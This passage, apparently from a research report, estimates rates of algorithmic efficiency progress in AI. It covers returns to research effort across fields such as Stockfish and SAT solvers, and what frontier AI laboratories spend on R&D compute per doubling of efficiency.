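Their explanation is that some innovations save more compute on larger training runs. They trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. To reach a loss of 3.4, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach a loss of 2.5, which takes a larger run, it needed 29 times less. Both losses exclude the part that no model can remove. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

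The gap widens because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose the removable loss is *a* × C^(−p) for an LSTM and *b* × C^(−q) for a Transformer, where *C* is training compute and *q* is larger than *p*. To match a Transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor of

k × C^(q/p − 1),

where *k* is a constant. If *p* and *q* were equal, the factor would be the same at every scale. If *q/p* is 1.25, to take an invented value, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the factor by about 1.8. A sixfold saving at 10¹⁶ operations then becomes 34-fold at 10¹⁹ and 190-fold at 10²², although nobody has changed either design.

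The other scale-dependent innovation is a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, and recommended increasing model size and text in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results only at small budgets. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate the newer rule's saving, but had to assume that developers had followed the older rule, which is unclear for many models.

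The table shows their totals for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Efficiency factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 8.5 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 |

The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88% of the doublings. For small models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain from better algorithms over the decade might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies for the same period.

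Scale dependence also affects what an efficiency trend over time means. The compute budgets of notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so an old innovation whose benefit increases with scale kept becoming more valuable. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of identical mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on ever larger budgets. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold.

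If this account is right, the 22,000-fold gain is a poor guide to the cost of the next doubling. Much of the gain came from spending more on training runs that used two existing ideas, and a count of researchers leaves out the cost of that compute. Recognising the next such idea could also be expensive, since its advantage might barely show in a small experiment.

The evidence for the total is weaker than the evidence for the small-scale results. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so estimates for the largest budgets extend the curve by several orders of magnitude. A small error in the curve's slope becomes a large error in the total. Epoch AI's description of the paper gives a gain of over 20,000 at 10²³ operations, while the paper's current figure is 3,360 at about an eighth of that budget. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule still account for most of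 the doublings when Gundlach and colleagues change the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction.

Better settings for the LSTMs could also shrink the Transformer's advantage, since developers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and few have tried as hard with LSTMs. Even without such corrections, the reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than the regression's estimate of 22,000. Better data and untested innovations may explain some of the difference, or the estimate may have been too high.

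### Benchmark scores and catching up

Few developers now judge a new model by how well it predicts Wikipedia text. They use benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks, but a benchmark becomes useless for measuring progress once most models score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

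capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where *k* shows how much extra compute helps and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in each family differ in size but share a training method, so differences between them mostly reflect compute.

The average value of *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is very sensitive to *k*. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 and the LLaMA 3.1 family gives 20, and the intervals for the three families together run from 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the highest *b* instead of the most capable ones, they got a factor of 9. They assume, as in the earlier regressions, that the saving is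 the same at every scale.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a higher figure for a different quantity, the rate at which the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. For each of about a dozen capability levels, the analysis fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less compute than any before them. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average that gives more weight to the levels the author trusted most falls by a factor of about 60.

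Some of these lines are based on very little data. At one level, two models released five weeks apart give a factor of about 2 a year, while at another, six models released within seven months give about 30,000 a year. The author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were largely responsible for the result. The author removed both and got a weighted average of 44× per year and the same median of 16×. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought the figures were too high. Newer models may have more training aimed at the benchmarks, and many use extra computation to reason before they answer, which training compute doesn't include. Both agreed that 3× per year was too low for catch-up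 progress.

Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because a later developer can use the first model's output. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an earlier language model, with 3% of the training compute. The 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT itself. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, which is one explanation for their lower rate.

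Epoch AI's overall guess is that training efficiency has risen by a factor of 10 a year in recent years, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This includes gains from better data and from all stages of training. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although their designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the difference. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and a research budget that lists only labour, experiment compute and model usage would miss most of that spending.

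*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the narrowest estimate of the gain from better training algorithms. Excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, it estimates a gain of less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The author has never trained a language model and asks for corrections, but the estimate is consistent with the ablations.

The post also disputes a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithmic progress is now about a factor of 4 a year. The author suspects that this figure counts some improvements twice. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, counting their work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would duplicate an improvement already included in the growth in chips.

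### Training GPT-2 again

These rates can be checked against GPT-2, which people have continued to reproduce. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold saving, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. METR gives the same total for the NanoGPT speedrun "by some measures". The speedrun began in 2024 and accounts for roughly 30-fold of the saving, so the remaining factor of more than 20 would have to come from earlier years.

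Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* reports Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reproduction. Willison (2026) quotes a later cost figure from Karpathy's nanochat project and an estimate of what OpenAI's original run cost.

| Training run | Hours | Price per hour | Total cost | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 168 | $256 | $43,000 | 1 |
| Karpathy, 2024 | 24 | $28 | $672 | 64-fold |
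| Karpathy, January 2026 | 3.04 | $24 | $73 | 600-fold |

If the original run cost $50,000, at the upper end of the estimates, the cost had fallen about 75-fold by 2024. Whatever the original cost, much of the reduction came from hardware. The hourly price fell by a factor of 9, and the newer chips also did more work per hour.

The 600-fold reduction in cost includes the effect of cheaper hardware and the 700-fold saving in time doesn't, so the first figure doesn't confirm the second. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a rough split of the 600 into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data. These factors were chosen to fit the total, so they aren't independent measurements. On this split, the saving without cheaper hardware is 100-fold (about 1.9-fold a year), which is a seventh of the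 700-fold figure.

The targets differ too. Karpathy's latest run matches GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and he trained the model on educational web pages, which probably help with such tests. Speedrun contestants have to reach a fixed loss on a given collection of web text, so they can't gain by finding better data.

### The price of a fixed score

The price of running a trained frontier model that reaches a given score on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Better algorithms account for a factor of about 3 a year, an estimate that uses only open models, to limit the effect of competition between suppliers, and adjusts for falling hardware prices.

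This figure is almost the same as the 2.8 from the regression on language models, but the two measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, which produces small models that are cheap to run but requires someone to have trained a large one first. Over the same period, the price of running the best models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and did more reasoning for each answer.

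Calculating a research cost requires a rate that matches the effort being counted. Dividing a catch-up rate by one laboratory's wage bill, for example, would credit that laboratory with work that the developers of the first, more expensive model had paid for. The table converts each estimate to a factor per year.

| Estimate | What falls | Period | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, retraining | Compute to match AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
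| Erdil and Besiroglu, regression | Compute for a given accuracy on ImageNet | 2012–2022 | 2.5 (1.4 to 8) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, regression | Pre-training compute for a given loss | 2012–2023 | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3; later 1.5 to 64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 budgets | Compute compared with an LSTM | 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10¹⁶ operations | Compute compared with an LSTM | about ten years | 1.3 |
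| Ho and colleagues, benchmarks | Training compute for a given capability | to 2025 | 6 (1 to 50) |
| MIRI, catching up | Least training compute for a capability already reached | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |
| GPT-2, training time | Time to match GPT-2, hardware excluded | 2019–2026 | 2.5 |
| GPT-2, cost in 2024 | Dollars to reproduce GPT-2, hardware included | 2019–2024 | 2.3 to 2.4 |
| GPT-2, cost in 2026 | Dollars to match GPT-2 on 22 tests, hardware included | 2019–2026 | 2.5 |
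| Price of a fixed score | Dollars to run a model at a given benchmark score | recent years | 5 to 10 (about 3 from algorithms) |

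## Research effort set against progress

A program's efficiency might triple every year with a team of constant size, or with a team that also triples every year. The next doubling in efficiency will cost far more in the second case. Estimating the cost of research therefore requires records of effort as well as gains.

### Research productivity in the US economy

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measure research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) summarises their finding that research effort rose and research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms.

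The broadest case Bloom and his co-authors study is the US economy as a whole. They measure research output by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. For the input, they estimate the number of researchers by dividing national investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education.

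From 1948 to 2014, this research input grew by 5.15% a year, or nearly 30-fold, while total factor productivity grew by 1.41% a year, or about 2.5-fold. If productivity growth had stayed at its average rate, a researcher in 2014 would have contributed about a thirtieth as much to that growth as a researcher in 1948. Dividing productivity growth by the growth in research input gives returns to research, *r*, of 0.27. Bloom and his co-authors' central estimate is 0.32, at which each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much effort as the last.

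Erdil and colleagues refitted the same data and got an *r* of about 0.25. They also tested whether the number of researchers explains productivity growth at all. The exponent λ in the research equation measures how strongly progress responds to effort, and they could not rule out that it was zero (p = 0.13). Researchers and productivity both rose so steadily that the correlation between them is 0.974. As a result, 67 years of data contain only about as much information as three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. The estimate of 0.32 is reasonable if one already believes that more researchers produce more progress, but the data provide little evidence for that belief.

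### Tests and playing strength in Stockfish

The same survey gives its most detailed software estimate for the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers publish their results and records of much of their effort. They test proposed changes on Fishtest, a public system that spreads test games over many computers. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed per day as their measure of research input.

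For the output they used 255 measurements of Stockfish's Elo rating and converted each gain into an efficiency factor with the formula

efficiency factor = e^(Elo gain / 143).

By this formula, about 99 Elo points correspond to one doubling of efficiency. The formula's constant comes from a rule that a major Stockfish contributor recommended for estimating how much the program gains from extra computing time.

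They then fitted the research equation, with a random term that allows for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted neural networks. The best fit has λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives *r* = 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are roughly normal, the 90% interval runs from 0.58 to 1.07, so *r* is probably below 1 but could be slightly above it.

The separate exponents help estimate costs. With β at 0.48 and a constant number of tests per day, each doubling of efficiency takes 39% more tests than the last. With λ at 0.39, doubling the number of tests per day speeds up progress by only 31%. Developers who want each doubling to come as quickly as the last would need 2.3 times as many tests each time, and most of that increase comes from keeping up the pace.

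Dividing the 55% annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests gives an *r* of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. This simpler calculation works when effort and efficiency have both been growing exponentially for a long time. It fails badly in a younger project, because a team of constant size still makes progress, and dividing that progress by zero growth in effort would make the returns infinite. Many estimates of *r* for AI still use this method because nothing better is available.

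The fitted value of *r* also depends on how Elo gains are converted into doublings of computation. The formula uses a single rate, although Hippke's tests showed that a rating gain is worth far more computation on a fast machine than on a slow one. If a doubling were worth 70 points, as Hippke once assumed, the same gains would equal 1.4 times as many doublings, and *r* would rise to about 1.17. The choice of rate therefore determines whether Stockfish's *r* is above or below 1.

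The evidence that testing drives progress is stronger here than for the US economy, with a p-value of 0.004. Erdil and colleagues also fitted models with and without an effect of testing to the first 80% of the data and used them to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as likely under the model with the effect, which is only a modest advantage for a model with an extra parameter.

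Neither result shows whether effort causes progress, progress causes effort, or both. A breakthrough may attract developers who have more ideas to test. Or people may put in more effort when progress slows, which would hide part of the benefit of that effort. Economists call this an endogeneity problem, and it can bias results in either direction. The usual remedy is to find something that affects progress only by changing the amount of effort, such as a gift of computers made for unrelated reasons. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable but found none convincing.

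A count of tests measures experiments and leaves out the hours developers spend thinking of changes and writing them. The 0.825 figure is therefore the return to testing, which may differ from the return to labour.

### Fields with only an average rate of progress

Computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solving and linear programming have no daily record of this kind. For each, Erdil and colleagues had one average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by counting the different people who had published papers on each subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of research literature.

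One rate of progress cannot determine three unknowns, so they used Bayesian inference. They began with a broad range of possible values, giving *r* a 90% chance of lying between 0.027 and 37.5, then narrowed it by giving more weight to values that made the observed progress likely. The result depends on both the data and their assumptions, and a single observation is not enough to check whether the equation fits.

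Company data also allow an estimate of *r* for language models. Cunningham and colleagues assume that pre-training efficiency triples each year. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories and the supply of AI chips have each roughly tripled each year, so research effort has too, whatever weight each input is given. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives an *r* of about 1.

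The last column of the table converts each *r* into the ratio of the effort for one doubling to the effort for the previous one, 2^(1/r), assuming that doublings keep arriving at a steady pace. Brackets show 90% intervals, and the interval for Stockfish again assumes normal errors.

| Field | Output | Input proxy | *r* | Effort per doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Total factor productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 to 0.32 | 9 to 16 |
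| Stockfish | Elo converted to efficiency | Tests per day | 0.83 (0.58 to 1.07) | 2.3 (1.9 to 3.3) |
| Linear programming | Speed, doubling every 6.3 years | Authors | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 1.9 (1.3 to 17) |
| Computer vision | Training efficiency, doubling every 9 months | Authors | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.6 (1.3 to 2.3) |
| Reinforcement learning | Experience needed to learn a task, halving every 11 months | Authors | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.5 (1.2 to 4.5) |
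| SAT solvers | Speed, doubling every 2 years | Authors | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 1.2 (1.1 to 1.7) |
| Language models | Pre-training efficiency, tripling every year | Staff and AI chips | about 1 | about 2 |

The software estimates are all much higher than those for the US economy, which suggests that the difficulty of finding new ideas has grown more slowly in software than in the economy as a whole. The intervals are too wide to rank the software fields. For linear programming, each doubling could take anywhere from 1.25 to 17 times as much research effort as the last. After three further doublings, the effort per doubling would have roughly doubled at the low end of that range and grown nearly 5,000-fold at the high end.

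The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has the weakest basis because the two-year doubling time for their speed was inferred rather than measured. Erdil and colleagues combined the finding by Fichte and colleagues that software had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. Epoch AI, in its summary of the survey, describes none of the four author-based estimates as significantly above 1, although the 90% interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above it. Epoch AI gives more weight to the Stockfish estimate because the data are better.

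The choice of output matters just as much in linear programming. The 6.3-year doubling time comes from the ninefold speedup that Koch and colleagues found. Dividing growth rates gives an *r* of 1.51 for that speedup, which implies that the number of authors grew by about 7.5% a year. Koch and colleagues also found a 50-fold speedup for mixed-integer problems, which would give an *r* of 2.7 with the same growth in authors.

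Later users of these estimates have had to choose one value from this range. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 as a typical value for software, which means that at a steady pace each doubling takes about 1.7 times as much research effort as the last. It allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in the exponent behind that figure.

### Weaknesses in the measures of effort

The intervals in the table hold only if the input proxy is right, and each proxy leaves out a lot. Author counts weight a student's first paper and a senior researcher's full-time work equally. This matters most in a fast-growing field. The figures for computer vision imply that the number of authors grew by almost 90% a year, and many of the newcomers may have contributed little to training efficiency. If useful effort grew by only 50% a year, dividing the growth rates would give an *r* of 2.3, compared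 with 1.45 using the author count.

Borrowed ideas cause a similar bias. Language models use residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network and were inspired largely by work in computer vision. A count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed them. Bloom and his co-authors had this problem when they studied the price of light, which fell because of better electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They dropped the case because they could not measure all the relevant research. Counting the borrowed work would tend to raise *r*, because broad measures of effort usually grow more slowly than narrow ones.

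Leaving out the growth in experiment compute biases the estimates the other way. AI laboratories gave their researchers far more computation each year, and when effort is measured by counting authors, the progress this computation made possible is attributed to the researchers. Epoch AI notes that software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. If so, doubling the number of researchers without doubling their computation would achieve less than an author-based *r* implies.

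Some of the measured progress may also have come from better training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay in which Beren Millidge argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If half of the doublings in language models came from data, and developers paid for that data from a budget not counted as research effort, the true *r* for work on algorithms would be half the estimate. The source of the gain also affects future costs. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pre-training text was probably a one-time boost, while data for later stages of training may be easier to keep producing, partly because AI systems could help make it.

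The output measure adds further uncertainty. Eth and Davidson, who argue that AI software is improving faster than research effort is growing, assume that efficiency doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between doubling times of eight months for training and four months for running a model. The four-month figure is based on prices, so it reflects more than better software. Using six months instead of eight raises *r* by a third without any new evidence about research.

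Since these biases push in both directions, correcting only one of them could make an estimate worse.

### Experiments and adjustments

Anson Ho, a co-author of the 2024 survey, and the economist Parker Whitfill concluded in 2025 that more analysis of historical records would not resolve the question. They showed how much the answer depends on the proxy by estimating *r* for language models in two ways. The central estimate was above 1, and higher than the one for computer vision, when they counted published papers, but *r* was just under 1 when they used the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute.

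They also doubted that the research equation would hold for automated research, which might increase research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. Economists developed the equation for economies in which effort grows by a few per cent a year. It puts no limit on how much work can be done in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress almost at once. In practice, some experiments take weeks, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

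Ho and Whitfill therefore proposed experiments. One would give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team improves an algorithm. Random budgets would not depend on a team's past success, which removes the endogeneity problem that affects the Stockfish estimate. Another would train models with controlled combinations of old and new data and algorithms, to separate the progress due to each. A third would test whether improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones. They acknowledged that this third kind may need as much computation as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

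Randomising labour as well would show how the two inputs combine, but it is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour in such an experiment. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Managers could answer quickly, but they may not know what they would achieve under conditions they have never experienced.

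The alternative is to correct an imperfect estimate step by step. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by the research institute Forethought, starts with an *r* of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusts it for a future in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

| Adjustment | Multiplier | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
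| Developers can use efficiency gains to train more capable models | 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines that suit new kinds of algorithm | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Forethought gives a range that extends a factor of 3 on either side of the result, from 0.4 to 3.6. It estimates a probability of about 60% that progress would speed up at first, close to the share of its distribution above 1.

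This *r* is not comparable with those in the earlier table, which measure gains in efficiency. Forethought also counts gains in capability, by asking how many extra copies of an AI system would be equally useful. Its *r* also measures only the return to intellectual work, with experiment compute held constant. The figure is relevant to forecasts of automated research, but a laboratory could not use it to estimate how much it will cost to halve its training compute again.

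Forethought acknowledges that several of the multipliers are guesses, and the median is sensitive to them. Removing the 1.45 multiplier for fine-tuning and similar methods would lower it to about 0.83. The 0.56 multiplier is the ratio of two doubling times for image recognition, 9 months from Erdil and Besiroglu and 16 months from OpenAI. Forethought attributes the difference to the growing scale of hardware, but OpenAI may also have measured slower progress because its accuracy target was easy, in which case the 0.56 multiplier lowers *r* too much.

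The adjustments make each assumption visible, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it. But they add no observations, and their range is wider than the 90% interval for computer vision they start from.

### When AI supplies the effort

Once AI systems do much of the research, better algorithms also add to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. Their condition is that the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

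*r* × (increase in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from better algorithms).

The paper measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Past models gained about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and the paper assumes that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency would have the same effect. If *r* is 1, the product exceeds 1 when each extra point of capability raises research effort by at least 15%, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

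For the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with the company's AI models. The company's best models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so a fourfold increase works out to about 9% per point. The researchers consider the engineers' estimate very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

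The conclusion depends heavily on *r*. At 9% per point, an *r* of about 1.8 would meet the condition, and that value is inside the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning. The paper's rate of algorithmic progress, a factor of 3 a year, covers only pre-training. Epoch AI's guess for all stages of training is a factor of 10. At that rate, if research effort still tripled each year, *r* would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the condition would also be met. But part of that faster progress came from spending on data, which should then count as research effort, and that would lower *r*.

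Research effort may already be growing faster than the calculation assumes. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress did not speed up to match, current returns are lower than the historical ratio. In a research note for METR, two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

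Acceleration could also stop soon after it starts if AI systems improve only some parts of the training process, because the other parts would limit the total gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to test, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new architectures, which take many more.

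## Experiment compute and spending at AI laboratories

Counts of staff, papers and tests measure how fast research effort has grown, but not what it costs. Press reports and stock-market filings now allow rough dollar estimates for a few AI laboratories.

### What the laboratories spend

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models). Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to final training runs, which directly produced released models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

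Neither figure is precise. The $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so it relies on projections for the last quarter. It also includes $2 billion for research compute, which Epoch AI got by doubling a reported $1 billion that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive of the final runs, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion.

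The split between final training runs and other R&D compute seems to be typical. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) made the same kind of estimate for two much smaller Chinese companies that had just gone public. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

Staff costs are harder to find. Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts shows that MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, and that Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of that year. R&D compute therefore cost two and a half to three times as much as all staff, including those who did no research. Press reports put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else except inference.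 The company's prospectus later showed higher totals. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, operating expenses were $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion went to compute and infrastructure for all purposes and the remaining $5.3 billion to staff, marketing and other costs.

Spending has risen steeply since then. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use of its models in the first half of 2026, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute for all purposes in the third quarter. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, but the share for research isn't public.

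### Dividing spending by doublings

If training efficiency triples every year, it doubles log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 times a year. OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 then cost

$5 billion / 1.6 ≈ $3.2 billion per doubling.

The table repeats the calculation for other budgets, including the $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on R&D compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. It also uses two other estimates of the rate of progress: Epoch AI's guess of a factor of 10 a year for all stages of training, and the much lower figure of 30% a year for training algorithms alone.

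| R&D compute budget | Per year | Cost per doubling at 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $3.2 billion | $1.5 billion | $13 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025, projected | $9 billion | $5.7 billion | $2.7 billion | $24 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $11 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, annualised | $11.9 billion | $7.5 billion | $3.6 billion | $31 billion |

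The choice of rate changes the estimate ninefold, far more than any correction to the budgets would. Adding staff costs to OpenAI's 2024 budget, in the same proportion to compute as at MiniMax and Z.ai, raises the $3.2 billion estimate to about $4.3 billion. Leaving out the final training runs instead lowers it to $2.9 billion.

If the rate of progress is constant, the cost per doubling rises as fast as the budget, by 80% in a year at OpenAI and almost fivefold at Anthropic. This is weak evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, because nobody has measured each laboratory's efficiency gains year by year, and a company that raises more money may spend more on the same search.

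If doubling efficiency costs $3.2 billion and every 1% costs the same, each 1% costs about $46 million. A 1% saving on OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 would have been worth only about $5 million that year, while a 1% saving on all of its compute, including experiments and inference, would have been worth $68 million. Efficiency research at this price therefore pays only if the improvements also make experiments or finished models cheaper to run, or if the company later trains much larger models.

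### Why the estimate is a rough upper bound

The calculation counts the whole research budget as spending on efficiency, although much of it goes to other work. OpenAI's 2024 spending also produced a video generator, Sora Turbo, and the first of its models trained to reason at length before answering. Research budgets also fund safety work, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports took about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute in a sample week in July 2026. If half of OpenAI's R&D compute went to work other than efficiency, the cost per doubling would fall to $1.6 billion.

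Laboratories also pay to rediscover what their rivals already know. If three companies each spend $5 billion and find the same improvements, together they spend $9.5 billion per doubling, although one of them could have made the discoveries for a third of that. Denain and Wu say a company can avoid the duplication by reading publications, hearing rumours, training on a rival's output or just learning that something is possible.

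If this saves a lot of experimentation, companies behind the frontier should devote a larger share of R&D compute to final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's high share also depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu could only estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, though that is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind them. Three companies are too few to show how much a follower saves.

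Leaving out the cost of published research makes the estimate too low. If a third of OpenAI's gains came from outside, its own research produced about 1.1 doublings in the year, at a cost of $4.7 billion each. The $3.2 billion estimate is therefore an upper bound only if including spending on other goals raises it by more than leaving out published research lowers it. That seems likely given how much else the budget covers, but no laboratory has published the figures needed to confirm it.

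### The cost of AI agents per researcher

Since 2024, laboratories have added a third cost to labour and experiments, which is the AI inference their researchers use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, at the API prices that outside developers pay. The median was near zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August, according to Willison's (2026) description of OpenAI's chart. His best guess is that the jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

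The average must be well above the median. The top tenth of users contribute at least $700 a day to the average per researcher, and the next 40% contribute at least $240. The average is therefore at least $940 a day, or about $235,000 over 250 working days. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

API prices include a profit margin, so OpenAI's own cost is lower. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026. At that margin, $940 of usage would cost about $140 to supply. But a chip running an agent can't also run an experiment or serve a customer, so when chips are scarce, the API price may be closer to what OpenAI gives up.

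OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. The company's supply of compute had also grown significantly, so the increase may not mean that agents had removed a limit on research. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

Researchers can quickly find uses for spare chips. After OpenAI tightened security around Astra that month, the number of chips assigned to models of that class in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models.

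### Testing ideas at larger scale

A test with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text takes about a hundred times as much compute. Denain and Wu convert compute to money with the formula

cost = operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour,

where utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, within the ranges they use, a run of 10²² operations on an Nvidia H800 chip costs about $22,000. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the low end of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, costs about $22 million. Idle time, failed jobs and debugging make experiments dearer than this, because researchers keep chips less busy than a final run does.

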